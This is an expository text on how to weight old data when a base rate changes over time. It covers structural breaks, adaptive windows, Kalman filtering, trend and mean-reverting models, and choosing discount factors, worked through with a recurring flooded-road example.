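In a large collection of US macroeconomic series, Boot and Pick found that breaks large enough to matter for forecasting were two to three times rarer than a standard test indicated. Forecasts that took only those breaks into account were substantially more accurate on average. They also show that Pesaran and colleagues' optimal forecast is a weighted average of the full-record forecast and the post-break forecast. A forecaster can therefore move gradually from the first to the second as evidence for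 a break accumulates. When a break is small and its date uncertain, however, the full-record forecast alone tends to do better than the weighted average.

### When nobody knows the date

Calculating the optimal weights requires knowing both the date and the size of the break. According to Pesaran and colleagues, getting the date right is generally more important. As the record grows, an error in the date affects the weights in proportion to 1/T, where T is the total number of cases, while an error in the size affects them only in proportion to 1/T².

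Once a break is clearly larger than the sampling error, it is best to rely mostly on the new cases, whatever the break's exact size. With 100 cases and a break after case 95, doubling the break size d from 1 to 2 raises the weight of each new case only from 16.7% to 19.1%. With d = 1, moving the break back to case 90 lowers that weight from 16.7% to 9.1%, because there are ten new cases instead of five. For small breaks in short records, the size matters as well. With the break after case 95, raising d from 0.5 to 1 increases the weight of each new case from 11.3% to 16.7%.

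Estimating the break from the data works only if the break is obvious. Pesaran and colleagues simulated 10,000 records of 100 cases with a break after case 95. When they estimated the break's date and size and used them in the formula, the squared error for d = 2 was 68% lower than with equal weights, which ignore the break. For d = 0.5, it was 2% higher.

Their alternative is to average the optimal weights over all the dates on which the break might have happened. If every date is equally likely and the record is long, the weight of a case that is k periods from the end of the record is approximately proportional to

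ln(T/k)

This approximation does not depend on the size of the break. Although the change was sudden, the weights decline smoothly with age because older cases are more likely to predate it. With 100 cases, a case ten periods back counts half as much as the newest, and a case 50 periods back counts 15% as much. On the flood record, these weights give an estimate of 32%, the same as exponential forgetting with λ = 0.95.

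In the simulations with a break after case 95, the averaged weights reduced the squared error by 5% for d = 0.5 and by 22% for d = 2. Averaging is safer than estimating the break when the break is small, but much less effective when it is large. The reductions rose to 9% and 53% when the forecaster knew roughly where the break was, in the last quarter of the record but not in its final 2%.

Pesaran and colleagues also forecast output in nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009, using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Forecasts based on estimated break dates did poorly, while the averaged weights improved the most on equal weighting.

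### Several breaks

With two or more breaks, the newest cases should not always get the highest weight. Pesaran and colleagues give an example with 100 cases. The level was half a noise unit below today's for the first 30 cases, 1.5 noise units above it for the next 30, and equal to it for the last 40. The optimal weight is 1.36% for each of the oldest cases, 0.46% for each of the middle ones and 1.13% for each of the newest.

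The oldest cases pull the estimate down and the middle ones pull it up. The weights make these biases cancel almost exactly, so the forecaster gets the lower variance of a larger sample with almost no added bias. The oldest cases get more weight because the middle ones are three times as far from today's level. The mean squared error is 0.011, less than half the 0.025 from using only the last 40 cases.

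The benefit depends heavily on knowing the size and direction of both gaps. If the first 30 cases had actually been half a unit above today's level instead of below, the same weights would give a mean squared error of 0.18, about seven times that of the last 40 cases alone. Early data about a base rate are seldom good enough to determine such gaps.

### How long a window for gradual drift?

If the rate changes a little every period, there is no break to date, and the question becomes how far back the window should go. (For a rate that wanders at random, the same 2013 paper finds weights that are close to exponential.) For a rate that moves by at most Δ per period, the bound from Han and colleagues combines a sampling error of order 1/√R with a drift error of order RΔ. Setting the two equal explains the power of −2/3 in their rule for the best window:

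1/√R = RΔ, so R^(3/2) = 1/Δ and R = Δ^(−2/3)

At this balance point, both errors are of order Δ^(1/3), so drift that is eight times slower only halves them.

This calculation leaves out constant factors, but they are easy to restore for a steady trend. The sampling variance of a yes/no rate is p(1 − p)/R, and the window's average lags the current rate by about RΔ/2. The sum of the variance and the squared lag is smallest at

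R = (2p(1 − p)/Δ²)^(1/3)

If the flood rate is near 40% and climbs by 0.8 percentage points a year, the best window is about 20 years. Even with that window, the typical error is almost 14 points, mostly from sampling. This is a reason to fit the trend directly if there is evidence for one.

The same power appears in much more complicated settings. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) derives it for a system that routes queries among language models whose results change over time.

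Inoue and colleagues prove that the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the length of the whole record. Δ does not appear in their result, but the result is consistent with a window proportional to Δ^(−2/3). They treat the rate as a smooth function of t/T, the fraction of the record that has elapsed, so the total movement from start to finish is the same however many cases there are. The movement per case is then proportional to 1/T, and substituting Δ = 1/T into Δ^(−2/3) gives T^(2/3).

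The bound based on Δ allows the rate to move in any pattern, including abruptly, as long as no single step exceeds Δ. Inoue and colleagues instead assume a smooth path whose slope is never zero, but they allow outcomes to depend on one another and forecasts to use other variables.

The T^(2/3) result applies when observers record the same stretch of history in finer detail. Using monthly instead of yearly data multiplies T by 12 and the best number of observations by 5.2, so the window spans fewer than half as many years, provided each monthly observation is as noisy as a yearly one. Finding older data is not a reason to use a longer window. If an archivist extended the flood record back to 1500, the rate would still change just as fast per year, and the best window would stay the same.

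Neither formula gives a usable number, since Δ is usually unknown and Inoue and colleagues' result does not specify the constant of proportionality. In practice, they first test for any change and use the full record if they find none. Otherwise they fit a straight line to a fairly long recent stretch, take the end of the line as a provisional estimate of today's value, and select the window whose forecast is closest to it. For a single base rate, this is little more than using the end of the line as the forecast, so the forecast's accuracy depends on how accurate that estimate is.

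*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) extends the procedure to models that condense many economic series into a few common factors. In its simulations, choosing the window lost almost no accuracy when the relationships were stable, and reduced forecast error by at least 28% compared with using the full sample when they broke or drifted. Boot and Pick found that the original procedure forecast more accurately when its first step used their stricter test instead of the standard one.

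### Growing the window until the estimates disagree

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, showed that it is possible to choose a good window without knowing Δ and without estimating it. Estimating the drift directly is often hopeless, because each period supplies only one case. Their algorithm checks instead whether a longer window would still be an improvement:

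1. Start with a window of one case.
2. Compare the average over the latest R cases with the average over the latest 2R.
3. If the two differ by no more than a threshold based on sampling error, double R and repeat the comparison.
4. If they differ by more, or if fewer than 2R cases exist, stop and use the latest R.

Doubling the window from R to 2R periods always reduces the sampling error, so it is worth doing unless the older half adds enough drift to cancel the benefit. If the averages over the two windows are close, the older half cannot have added much drift, while a large gap means the rate must have changed within the last 2R periods.

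Mazzetto and Upfal compare the algorithm's error with a sum calculated for each window length: the sampling error plus the largest difference between today's rate and any earlier rate in the window. They prove that, with a probability the user sets in advance, the algorithm's error is at most a constant multiple of the smallest such sum, apart from a term that grows extremely slowly. If the rate never changed, the algorithm therefore does nearly as well as an average of the full record. If the rate moves back and forth within a narrow band, the algorithm can use many more cases than a rule based on the size of each step. They also prove that, for learning to classify cases, no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

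The constants make this guarantee almost useless for short records. With a 5% chance of failure and a single yes/no rate, the threshold in step 3 is about 16/√R for a window of R cases. For 16 cases, that is 400 percentage points. The gap between the two averages can never exceed 50 points, because the longer window contains the shorter one, and the threshold falls below 50 points only when R is more than about 1,000. On any 60-year record, the algorithm therefore keeps doubling until it runs out of data and returns a window of 32 years, even if the road flooded in each of the first 30 years and never since. The guaranteed error also includes a sampling term 21/4 times as large as the threshold. This term drops below 100 percentage points only after some 7,500 cases.

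*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) replaces the worst-case bound on sampling error with one calculated from the data, and compares each new window with several shorter ones instead of only the previous one. This helps most when there are many possible outcomes, such as which of thousands of products a customer will buy, where the earlier method needed to know the number of possible outcomes in advance. For a yes/no rate, the thresholds are still far too wide when there are only a few dozen cases.

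A forecaster with a short record can apply the same idea with a narrower threshold, but loses the guarantee. *Adaptive Derivative Estimation via Stein's Unbiased Risk* (2026) describes an established rule that picks the longest window whose estimate is statistically consistent with those of all shorter windows. The user decides how many standard errors count as consistent.

For the flood record, the forecast depends on that decision. If the candidate windows are 20, 40 and 60 years, and three of the six early floods fell in years 21 to 40, the three estimates are 40%, 27.5% and 23.3%. The first two differ by 1.8 standard errors, and the first and last by 2.2. A limit of 1.5 standard errors therefore selects the 20-year window and a forecast of 40%, a limit of 2 selects 40 years and 27.5%, and a limit of 2.5 selects the whole record and 23.3%. With so few cases, choosing the limit is much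 the same as deciding beforehand how much drift to expect.

Li and colleagues set the threshold by resampling. For each shorter window, they repeatedly resample its cases and record how far the estimate moves by chance. They reject a longer window if its estimate fits the recent cases worse than, say, 90% of the resampled estimates do. For the last 20 years of the flood record, this allows a gap of up to 20 percentage points. The estimate from the full 60 years is 16.7 points away, so the full record would pass, and the forecast would again be 23.3%.

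In Li and colleagues' simulations, the method often had lower errors than fixed windows, but not in every scenario. On market data, it reacted faster to the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Li and colleagues also prove that if an average has a single, sufficiently large break, the probability that the method rejects windows reaching too far past it approaches 1 as the number of observations grows. Daily prices can provide a thousand observations in about four years, compared with one a year for the road.

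## Models in which the underlying rate moves

A discount factor or a window tells a forecaster how to weight old cases without describing how the rate changes. Another approach is to write down a model of the rate's movement and work out which weights forecast best under it. The simplest such model has two equations:

outcome this year = rate this year + noise

rate next year = rate this year + step

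The noise and the steps are independent of each other and average zero, so the rate follows a random walk, with no built-in trend and no level it tends to return to. The weights depend on the drift-to-noise ratio δ, the typical size of a step divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For a yes/no outcome with a rate near 30%, the noise has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7), or 46 percentage points. If the rate typically moves by two points a year, δ is 0.044.

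### The Kalman filter

The standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy observations is the Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman. It stores an estimate of the current rate and the variance of that estimate. Each year it takes four steps:

1. Add the variance of one step to the variance of the estimate, because the rate may have moved.
2. Calculate the gain K, which is the variance of the estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance.
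3. Move the estimate a fraction K of the way toward the new outcome.
4. Multiply the variance of the estimate by 1 − K, because the outcome has supplied some information.

Suppose the estimated yearly flood rate for a road is 30%, with a standard deviation of ten points, and the rate moves by about two points a year. Step 1 raises the variance from 0.0100 to 0.0104. The noise variance is 0.21, so the gain is 0.0104/0.2204, or 4.7%. A flood raises the estimate to 33.3% and a dry year lowers it to 28.6%. In either case the standard deviation ends slightly below ten points.

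As the years pass, the uncertainty that drift adds in step 1 comes to equal the uncertainty that data remove in step 4, and the gain settles at a constant value. To find this value, measure all variances in units of the noise variance. If the variance is P after one update, step 1 makes it P + δ², and the gain is

K = (P + δ²)/(P + δ² + 1)

Step 4 then leaves a variance of (1 − K)(P + δ²), which is equal to K. Once the gain is constant, P is therefore also equal to K. Substituting K for P and simplifying gives

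K² = δ²(1 − K)

With a constant gain, the new estimate is (1 − K) times the old estimate plus K times the latest outcome. This is exponential forgetting with λ = 1 − K, so

δ = (1 − λ)/√λ

Economists reached this result by starting from the forecasting rule. In the 1950s Milton Friedman proposed that consumers forecast their income with an exponentially weighted average of past income. According to a lecture by QuantEcon, Friedman argued only that this was a plausible way to use the past. In 1960 John Muth found that it is the best possible forecast when income follows a random walk plus noise. Lang's *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts* (1987) shows that Muth's result is a special case of one in Wold's 1938 doctoral thesis. Pesaran and colleagues derive the same equation for δ from the year-to-year changes in the outcomes.

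Matsuda and Sekiguchi (1971), in *Models of the Human Forecasting Behavior*, reach the same equation by widening the previous year's posterior, as described earlier. Their forecaster multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/λ each year. In the long run, the ratio of the variance this adds to the noise variance is again (1 − λ)²/λ, or δ².

The equation leads to a convenient rule of thumb. When δ is small,

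half-life ≈ 0.69/δ

The table applies it to a yes/no outcome with a rate near 30%.

| Typical change in the rate per year | δ | λ | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.022 | 0.978 | 32 years |
| 2 points | 0.044 | 0.957 | 16 years |
| 5 points | 0.109 | 0.897 | 6 years |

When the rate follows a random walk, halving the typical step doubles the half-life. In the worst case considered earlier, where the rate always moves in the same direction, halving the speed lengthens the best window by only about 60%. Old cases stay useful for longer under a random walk because many of the steps cancel out.

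The equation also shows how much movement in the underlying rate a given discount factor assumes. For the flooded road, λ = 0.95 is appropriate if the flood rate typically changes by about 2.4 percentage points in a year, or about 19 points over 60 years. Someone who knows the river can judge whether those changes are plausible more easily than whether 0.95 is the right discount factor.

### Clark's formula for short records

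The best weights are exponential only when the record is long. Pesaran and colleagues give an exact formula for records of any length, which requires inverting a matrix. They warn that exponential weights can be a poor approximation when the record is short and λ is close to 1.

In an essay for *Actuarial Review*, the actuary Dave Clark offers a recursive formula for experience rating, in which an insurer adjusts a client's premium using the client's own past losses. The formula needs only a spreadsheet. If the losses had no random noise and the underlying risk followed a random walk, the latest year would get all the weight. If the underlying risk never changed, every year would count equally. Between these extremes, the weights depend on a "penalty", δ², which is the variance of the yearly drift divided by the variance of the random noise.

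With the years numbered from the oldest, Clark's assumptions give these weights before scaling them to add up to 100%:

D₁ = 1

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ + δ² × (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ)

Each year's weight exceeds the previous year's by δ² times the combined weight of all older years, because a change in the rate between two years makes every earlier year less relevant. The table shows the result for five years of data. The third row uses exponential weights with λ = 0.73, the discount factor that matches a penalty of 0.1 in a long record.

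| Weights | Oldest year | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Penalty 0.1 | 13.9% | 15.2% | 18.1% | 22.9% | 29.9% |
| Exponential, λ = 0.73 | 9.7% | 13.2% | 18.1% | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Penalty 1 | 1.8% | 3.6% | 9.1% | 23.6% | 61.8% |

With a penalty of 0.1, the oldest year should get almost 50% more weight than exponential forgetting gives it. The difference is small on the 60-year flood record, where the exact weights for the δ that corresponds to λ = 0.95 give an estimate of 31%, compared with 32% from exponential forgetting.

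### Random walks in log-odds and logarithms

A random walk in the rate itself can produce impossible values. Starting from 3%, two downward steps of two percentage points give a probability of −1%. Statisticians therefore usually apply the random steps to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and always convert back to a probability between 0 and 1. For event counts, they use the logarithm of the rate, which keeps the rate positive.

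On these scales, how much a step changes the rate depends on the current rate. A small step s in log-odds changes p by about s × p(1 − p). A step of 0.095 moves the rate by about two percentage points when it is 30%, but only about 0.1 points when it is 1%. For counts, a step of 0.1 in the logarithm changes the rate by about 10%, whether events occur daily or once a century.

The Kalman filter needs adapting here because a yes/no outcome is not a noisy measurement of the log-odds. *Expected Kullback-Leibler-based characterizations of score-driven updates* (2024) shows that the ordinary Kalman update moves the estimate in the direction that makes the latest outcome more likely. The same idea works for log-odds, raising the estimate after a success and lowering it after a failure.

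Triantafyllopoulos gives an approximate method that converts the forecaster's uncertainty into imaginary cases. If the log-odds have variance q after the allowance for drift, the equivalent number of imaginary cases is

1/(q × p(1 − p))

The forecaster adds the new outcome to these imaginary cases and converts the result back to log-odds. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a rate of 30% corresponds to 19 imaginary cases, about six of them successes, and a rate of 1% corresponds to 404 cases, four of them successes. When a rate is low, the number of successes is thus a better measure of what the forecaster knows than the number of cases.

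The right amount of forgetting also depends on the rate. A single yes/no outcome carries information p(1 − p) about the log-odds, so δ = s√(p(1 − p)), which falls as the rate p approaches 0 or 1. The next table compares half-lives for a fixed step in log-odds and a fixed step in percentage points. The two are equal when the rate is 30%.

| Current rate | Half-life if log-odds move by 0.095 a year | Half-life if the rate moves by 2 points a year |
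|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 years | 17 years |
| 30% | 16 years | 16 years |
| 5% | 33 years | 8 years |
| 1% | 73 years | 3 years |

The choice of scale makes little difference for common events, but for rare ones the two columns lead to opposite conclusions. A drift of two points a year is hardly possible when the rate is 1%, so the log-odds column is usually the more sensible one to use. Using it still means assuming that rare and common events change at the same proportional speed, and the data seldom contain enough rare events to check this.

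For counts, *Bellman filtering and smoothing for state-space models* (2020) lists the information that one period's count gives about the logarithm of its rate as r, the rate itself. So δ is s√r, and the half-life is proportional to 1/√r. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same relationship for streams of events, such as the firing of neurons, in *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes*. The noise variance of a count grows in proportion to its rate, but the variance of a proportional drift grows with the square of the rate, so at high rates drift dominates and the filter discounts older counts quickly.

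If the rate changes by about 10% a year, the half-life is 6.9 years for an event that happens once a year and 69 years for one that happens once a century. The longer half-life does not make up for the rarity of the events, because it contains only 0.7 events on average, compared with about seven in the shorter one.

Qin and colleagues also warn against estimating the rate from only the latest gap between events, an extreme form of forgetting that practitioners often use. For example, a two-year gap between floods would imply a rate of 0.5 a year. If events occur at random with a constant rate, the average of this estimate is infinite, because very short gaps produce enormous values.

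### Adding a trend

A random walk is as likely to go up as down, so exponential forgetting lags behind a rate that keeps rising. A trend model adds a slope, and stores estimates of both the current level and the yearly change. When an outcome arrives, the forecaster compares it with the level plus the slope and corrects both:

new level = old level + old slope + K × error

new slope = old slope + G × error

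The gains K and G determine how quickly the level and the slope respond. According to Gardner's review *Exponential smoothing*, Charles Holt developed this kind of method in the 1950s with support from the US Office of Naval Research, and described it in a 1957 memorandum that went unpublished until 2004. Matsuda and Sekiguchi show that a related method due to Brown amounts, in a long record, to fitting a straight line with exponentially declining weights.

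Suppose a county has several hundred riverside roads, and the share that flood each year has risen by exactly one percentage point a year, from 11% in year 1 to 70% in year 60. The table compares forecasts made at the end of year 60. All the trend forecasts start from the correct level and slope.

| Method | Year 61 | Year 70 | Year 90 | Year 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential forgetting, λ = 0.95 | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
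| Straight-line trend | 71% | 80% | 100% | 120% |
| Damped trend, factor 0.95 | 71% | 78% | 85% | 88% |
| Trend in log-odds | 71% | 79% | 91% | 96% |

Exponential forgetting is already 17 points too low for the next year. The straight line has no lag, but by year 110 it predicts that 120% of the roads will flood. Damping prevents this by multiplying the slope by a constant factor c, less than 1, once for each year ahead. The total future rise therefore cannot exceed the current slope times c/(1 − c). With c = 0.95 this limit is 19 points, so the forecast levels off at 89%.

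Damping is reasonable when a trend is likely to end at some unknown date. If the trend continues, the damped forecast will be too low, but by much less than one that ignores the trend. Extending a trend in log-odds keeps the forecast below 100% but still relies on the trend continuing. For counts, a trend in the logarithm has no ceiling. Growth of 20% a year multiplies a rate by about six in ten years and by about 9,100 in fifty.

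Estimating a slope also increases sampling error. For a single road with a flood rate near 40%, a long record and λ = 0.95, fitting a line instead of an average raises the typical sampling error in today's rate from 7.8 to 12.3 percentage points. The average lags by 19 years, so the line is more accurate only if the rate is rising or falling by more than about half a percentage point a year.

With λ = 0.95, the trend line gives negative weight to cases more than 39 years old, while the discounted average gives them a small positive weight. A flood 50 years ago therefore lowers the trend line's estimate of today's rate, because it suggests that floods were already common then and that the upward trend is weaker. As a result, data from before a break can distort the estimate more in a trend model than in a discounted average.

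### Rates that return to a long-run level

Many rates wander but tend to return to some level. A mean-reverting model describes this as

rate next year = μ + ρ × (rate this year − μ) + step

where μ (mu) is the long-run level and ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.9, a tenth of the gap between the rate and its long-run level closes each year, apart from new steps. With ρ = 1, the model is a random walk again.

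Applying the Kalman filter to this model gives a weighted average of the previous estimate, the latest outcome and μ. When the gain K is constant, this average has the same form as the anchored update by Donker van Heel and Shephard, with μ as the anchor and a discount factor of ρ(1 − K). How strongly the rate reverts to μ and how noisy the outcomes are then determine the anchor's share of the estimate.

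Actuaries face this problem when they combine a client's own record with the average of all clients. They call the weight on the client's record its credibility. The actuary Gary Venter notes that casualty insurers have used such related information since at least the early 1900s, sometimes in a fairly ad hoc way. *Credibility with Shifting Risk Parameters, Risk Heterogeneity, and Parameter Uncertainty* (Mahler, 1998) extends the method to clients whose risks change, for example when a driver starts commuting to a different town. In this model, the correlation between two years of a client's losses falls by a factor ρ for each year between them.

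In one of Mahler's examples, the variance of the true differences between clients is 1,000, the variance of the yearly noise is 5,000 and ρ is 0.9. With a long record, the best forecast for next year gives 10.6% of the weight to the latest year and gives each earlier year 21% less than the year after it. These weights have a half-life of three years, while the correlation between years has a half-life of 6.6. The weights fall faster because recent years already contain much of the information that older ones could add. Even a very long record gets only 51% of the total weight, and the average of all clients gets the other 49%. If the client's risk never changed, the record's share would approach 100% as the record grew.

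If there are no other roads from which to estimate μ, the forecaster has to estimate it from the road's own history, so old cases matter again. If the long-run level is the plain average of 60 years and gets 49% of the weight, every year counts for at least 0.8% of the forecast. Exponential forgetting with λ = 0.95 gives the first year only 0.25%. But a 60-year average is a less reliable estimate of the long-run level than it appears, because the rate changes slowly and neighbouring years are similar. With ρ = 0.9, even 60 years of perfectly measured rates would determine μ no better than four independent draws.

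*An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters* (Mahler, 1990) tests such weights on the percentage of games that 16 major-league baseball teams lost in each season from 1901 to 1960. The teams stand in for insurance clients, with the advantage that none left and their records are accurate. The correlation between a team's results in successive seasons was about 0.64. It fell to about 0.29 for seasons five years apart and 0.1 for seasons ten years apart.

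The best exponential weights put about 55% on the latest season, which corresponds to λ = 0.45 and δ = 0.8. They discount older seasons this quickly partly because each season had about 150 games, so a season's average is far less noisy than a single yes/no outcome and changes in a team's strength are easier to see. Combining the forecast with the league average of 50% helped most when little history was available. It reduced the typical error from 7.9 to 7.2 percentage points for forecasts based on only the latest season, but only from 7.1 to 6.9 for the best weights on ten seasons. Equal weights on ten seasons had a typical error of 8.4 points, even when combined with the league average.

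### Forecasts further ahead

Under a random walk, the best forecast is the same for every future year, since the rate is equally likely to rise or fall. Uncertainty grows with each year ahead, because each year adds the variance of another step. For a yes/no rate near 30% that moves by two points a year, the standard deviation of the estimate is 9.5 points today, 11.4 points ten years ahead and 17 points fifty years ahead.

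If the rate reverts to a long-run level, the forecast should move toward that level as the horizon grows, and the uncertainty eventually stops widening. Mahler's baseball data fit this pattern. When the forecast combined a team's latest season with the league average, the best weight on the latest season was about two-thirds for forecasts one season ahead and about a tenth for forecasts ten seasons ahead. In the National League, the typical error was 7.0 points one season ahead, 8.1 two seasons ahead, and only 8.8 ten seasons ahead.

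Trend forecasts lose accuracy faster, because the effect of an error in the slope grows with every year ahead. For the single road with a flood rate near 40%, the slope estimated with λ = 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.28 points a year. Fifty years ahead, that alone contributes about 14 points of uncertainty.

A discounted average alone gives the same number for next year and for fifty years from now, with no indication that the second forecast is less reliable. Adding a distribution around the estimate does not always fix this. The version of Smith's flattening that Triantafyllopoulos uses flattens the distribution only once, whatever the horizon, so the uncertainty is the same one year ahead as fifty years ahead.

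The width of the distribution over rates can change a forecast for several years even when it doesn't change the forecast for next year. If a road's flood rate is certain to be 10% a year, the chance of ten years without a flood is 35%. If the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, the chance of a flood next year is still 10%, but the chance of ten years without one is 48%. In a log-odds model, the width also affects the forecast for a single year. When the log-odds are normally distributed around the value for 5% with a standard deviation of 1, the average probability is about 7%, because the rate has much more room to rise than to fall.

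## Choosing the discount rate

The formulas so far take λ, the window or the size of a typical step as given. A long record can show which value would have forecast best. Most records of a single base rate are too short for this, so the forecaster has to estimate the value from similar records or judge how fast the rate changes.

### Replaying the record

To estimate λ from a record, a forecaster tries several values and keeps the one that produces the best forecasts. For each value, the forecaster goes through the cases in order and forecasts each one using only the cases before it. If a forecast also used the case it predicts, heavy discounting would always look good, because it would give most of the weight to that case's outcome.

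For yes/no outcomes, a common measure of success is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. If the forecast was a 17% chance of a flood, the score is ln(0.17), or −1.77, after a flood and ln(0.83), or −0.19, after a dry year. Scores closer to zero are better. The sum of the scores is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of outcomes, so if one λ has a total score 1 higher than another, the sequence was 2.7 times as probable under the first.

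Applying this to the flooded road requires exact dates. Suppose the 14 floods came in years 2, 9, 15, 22, 29, 35, 42, 44, 47, 49, 52, 54, 57 and 59. The table shows scores for the forecasts for years 21 to 60, so that each forecast is based on at least 20 years of data. All the forecasts include Laplace's two imaginary cases at full weight.

| λ | Half-life | Total log score | Forecast for year 61 |
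|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | none | −24.51 | 24% |
| 0.98 | 34 years | −24.33 | 28% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 years | −24.20 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 6.6 years | −24.39 | 39% |
| 0.80 | 3.1 years | −25.38 | 42% |

The value λ = 0.95 scores best, but only narrowly. Its forecasts made the 40 outcomes, taken together, 1.4 times as probable as equal weights did. A common rule of thumb treats any value whose total score is within about 1.9 of the best as compatible with the data. All five candidates meet that standard, but their forecasts for next year range from 24% to 42%.

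A single outcome can change which λ scores best. Without the flood in year 59, λ = 0.98 would have scored best, and equal weights would have beaten λ = 0.95. The estimated half-life would have risen from 13.5 to 34 years.

Estimating a discount from past errors is unreliable even in theory. *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability* (Hirano and Wright, 2018) studies the usual procedure in economics, which reserves the last part of the record for testing and picks the window or discount factor with the smallest squared forecast error. The paper considers changes too small for any statistical test to detect with certainty. When the underlying value drifted, the chosen windows varied widely, and some were the longest or shortest allowed. With exponential weights, the procedure often chose no discounting, even though the value followed a random walk.

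Hirano and Wright's alternative averages the start dates of all the permitted windows instead of choosing the window with the highest score. They convert each window's score into a weight, so windows with nearly equal scores get nearly equal weights. This gave accurate forecasts in their calculations and simulations. If all the windows have similar scores, though, the average start date falls near the middle of the permitted range, so the result depends on which windows the forecaster allowed.

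More records help more than a better procedure. If 20 roads had histories like this one and flooded independently, λ = 0.95 would beat equal weights by 6.3 in total score, a decisive margin. The roads could have different flood rates, as long as those rates drifted at a similar speed. Roads along the same river would add much less evidence, because they tend to flood in the same years.

### How much change a short record can reveal

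The flat score curve reflects a more basic limit. Suppose a rate of events doubles at a known date, and the record covers equally long periods before and after it. If there were n₁ events before and n₂ after, the natural estimate of the change is ln(n₂/n₁), and its standard error is approximately

√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

A doubling corresponds to ln 2, or 0.693, and to n₂ = 2n₁ on average. By the usual 5% standard, a change is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Setting

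0.693 = 1.96 × √(1.5/n₁)

gives n₁ = 12, so about 12 events before the change and 24 after it are needed. The next table gives the corresponding numbers for other changes.

| Change in the rate | Events before | Events after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% increase | 807 | 888 |
| 50% increase | 39 | 58 |
| Doubling | 12 | 24 |
| Tripling | 4 | 13 |

Even with 12 events before a doubling and 24 after, the test would miss the change about half the time, because the counts vary by chance and the estimated change falls below its true size about as often as above it. Detecting a doubling 80% of the time takes about twice as many events, roughly 25 before and 49 after. For something that used to happen once a decade, collecting even 12 and 24 events would take 120 years on each side of the change.

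These are favourable conditions. The same number of events provides less evidence of a change if the analyst has to search for the date or if the rate rises gradually. The flood record narrowly passes the 1.96 threshold with only 14 floods because the apparent increase is large, from 15% to 40%. In short records, changes that pass a test tend to be overestimated, because a modest change passes only when chance exaggerates it.

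A record with few events cannot show that a rate is stable. Someone who counts a dozen events equally because they show no significant change is assuming that the rate hardly changes. Choosing λ = 0.95 because it scored best is not much safer. With so few events, λ is mostly a prior judgement about how fast the underlying rate changes, and it is better to state that judgement openly.

Weights chosen by judgement can be close to the best ones. In an invented insurance example, Mahler assumes a plausible rate of change and calculates the best weights for five years of losses. The latest year gets 34%, followed by 24%, 17%, 13% and 12% for the earlier years. He notes that these are close to the 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% that another actuary had used. The agreement depends on the assumed rate of change, which Mahler chose for illustration.

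### Averaging over discount rates and windows

When a forecaster can't tell from the data which of several discount rates is best, they can make a forecast with each and average the results, most simply with equal weights. Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, do this with windows instead of discount rates. They make one forecast from a short recent window, another from a slightly longer one, and so on up to the full record, then average them equally. This method doesn't require estimating whether or when the base rate changed.

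One calculation uses 100 cases and a shortest window of five. If the level hasn't changed, averaging across windows increases the squared forecast error by 0.008 noise variances compared with using the full record. The squared error of the estimated level itself rises from 0.010 to 0.018, which is a substantial loss for someone who mainly wants to know the base rate. If the level shifted after case 90, averaging reduces the squared forecast error by 0.043 for a shift of 0.4 standard deviations of the noise, and by 0.309 for a shift of one standard deviation.

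Averaging also did better than looking for the break, unless the break was large. In a working version of their paper, Pesaran and Pick (2010) simulated 10,000 records and compared the average with forecasts based only on data after the last break detected by a standard procedure. For shifts of up to 0.4 standard deviations, the average's squared error was lower by 0.13 to 0.16 noise variances. For a shift of a full standard deviation, the detection method's squared error was lower, by 0.24 noise variances if the break came after case 90.

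Pesaran and Pick also forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock-market indices. Averaging over windows had the lowest average error among the methods they compared, which included rolling windows and exponential weights. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, because weekly returns are noisy.

Averaging over windows gives newer cases more weight, because the newest case is in every window and the oldest is only in the full record. If the windows run from one case to all T cases, the weight of a case k periods from the end is approximately proportional to ln(T/k). Averaging the optimal weights over every possible date of a single break gave the same formula, so uncertainty about the window length leads to the same discount as uncertainty about the break date.

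#### Weighting by past success

A Bayesian forecaster gives more weight to the discount rates that have predicted better. Starting from equal weights, each candidate's weight after every outcome is multiplied by the probability it gave to that outcome, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 100%. In the flood example, the forecaster ends with these weights after 40 forecasts:

| λ | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
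|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Weight after year 60 | 20% | 23% | 27% | 22% | 8% |

The data have reduced the weight of λ = 0.80 but left the other four values with similar weights. The combined forecast for year 61 is 32%, compared with 33% if all five keep equal weights.

The mixture's total log score is never more than ln K (1.61 for five candidates) below the best candidate's. This is because the probability the mixture gives to the whole sequence is the average of the probabilities from its K candidates, so it is at least 1/K of the best candidate's. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (Balsubramani, 2026) derives an exact step-by-step account of such shortfalls. For log scores, it implies that the total shortfall is the logarithm of the best candidate's final weight divided by its starting weight, which here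 is ln(0.268/0.20), or 0.29.

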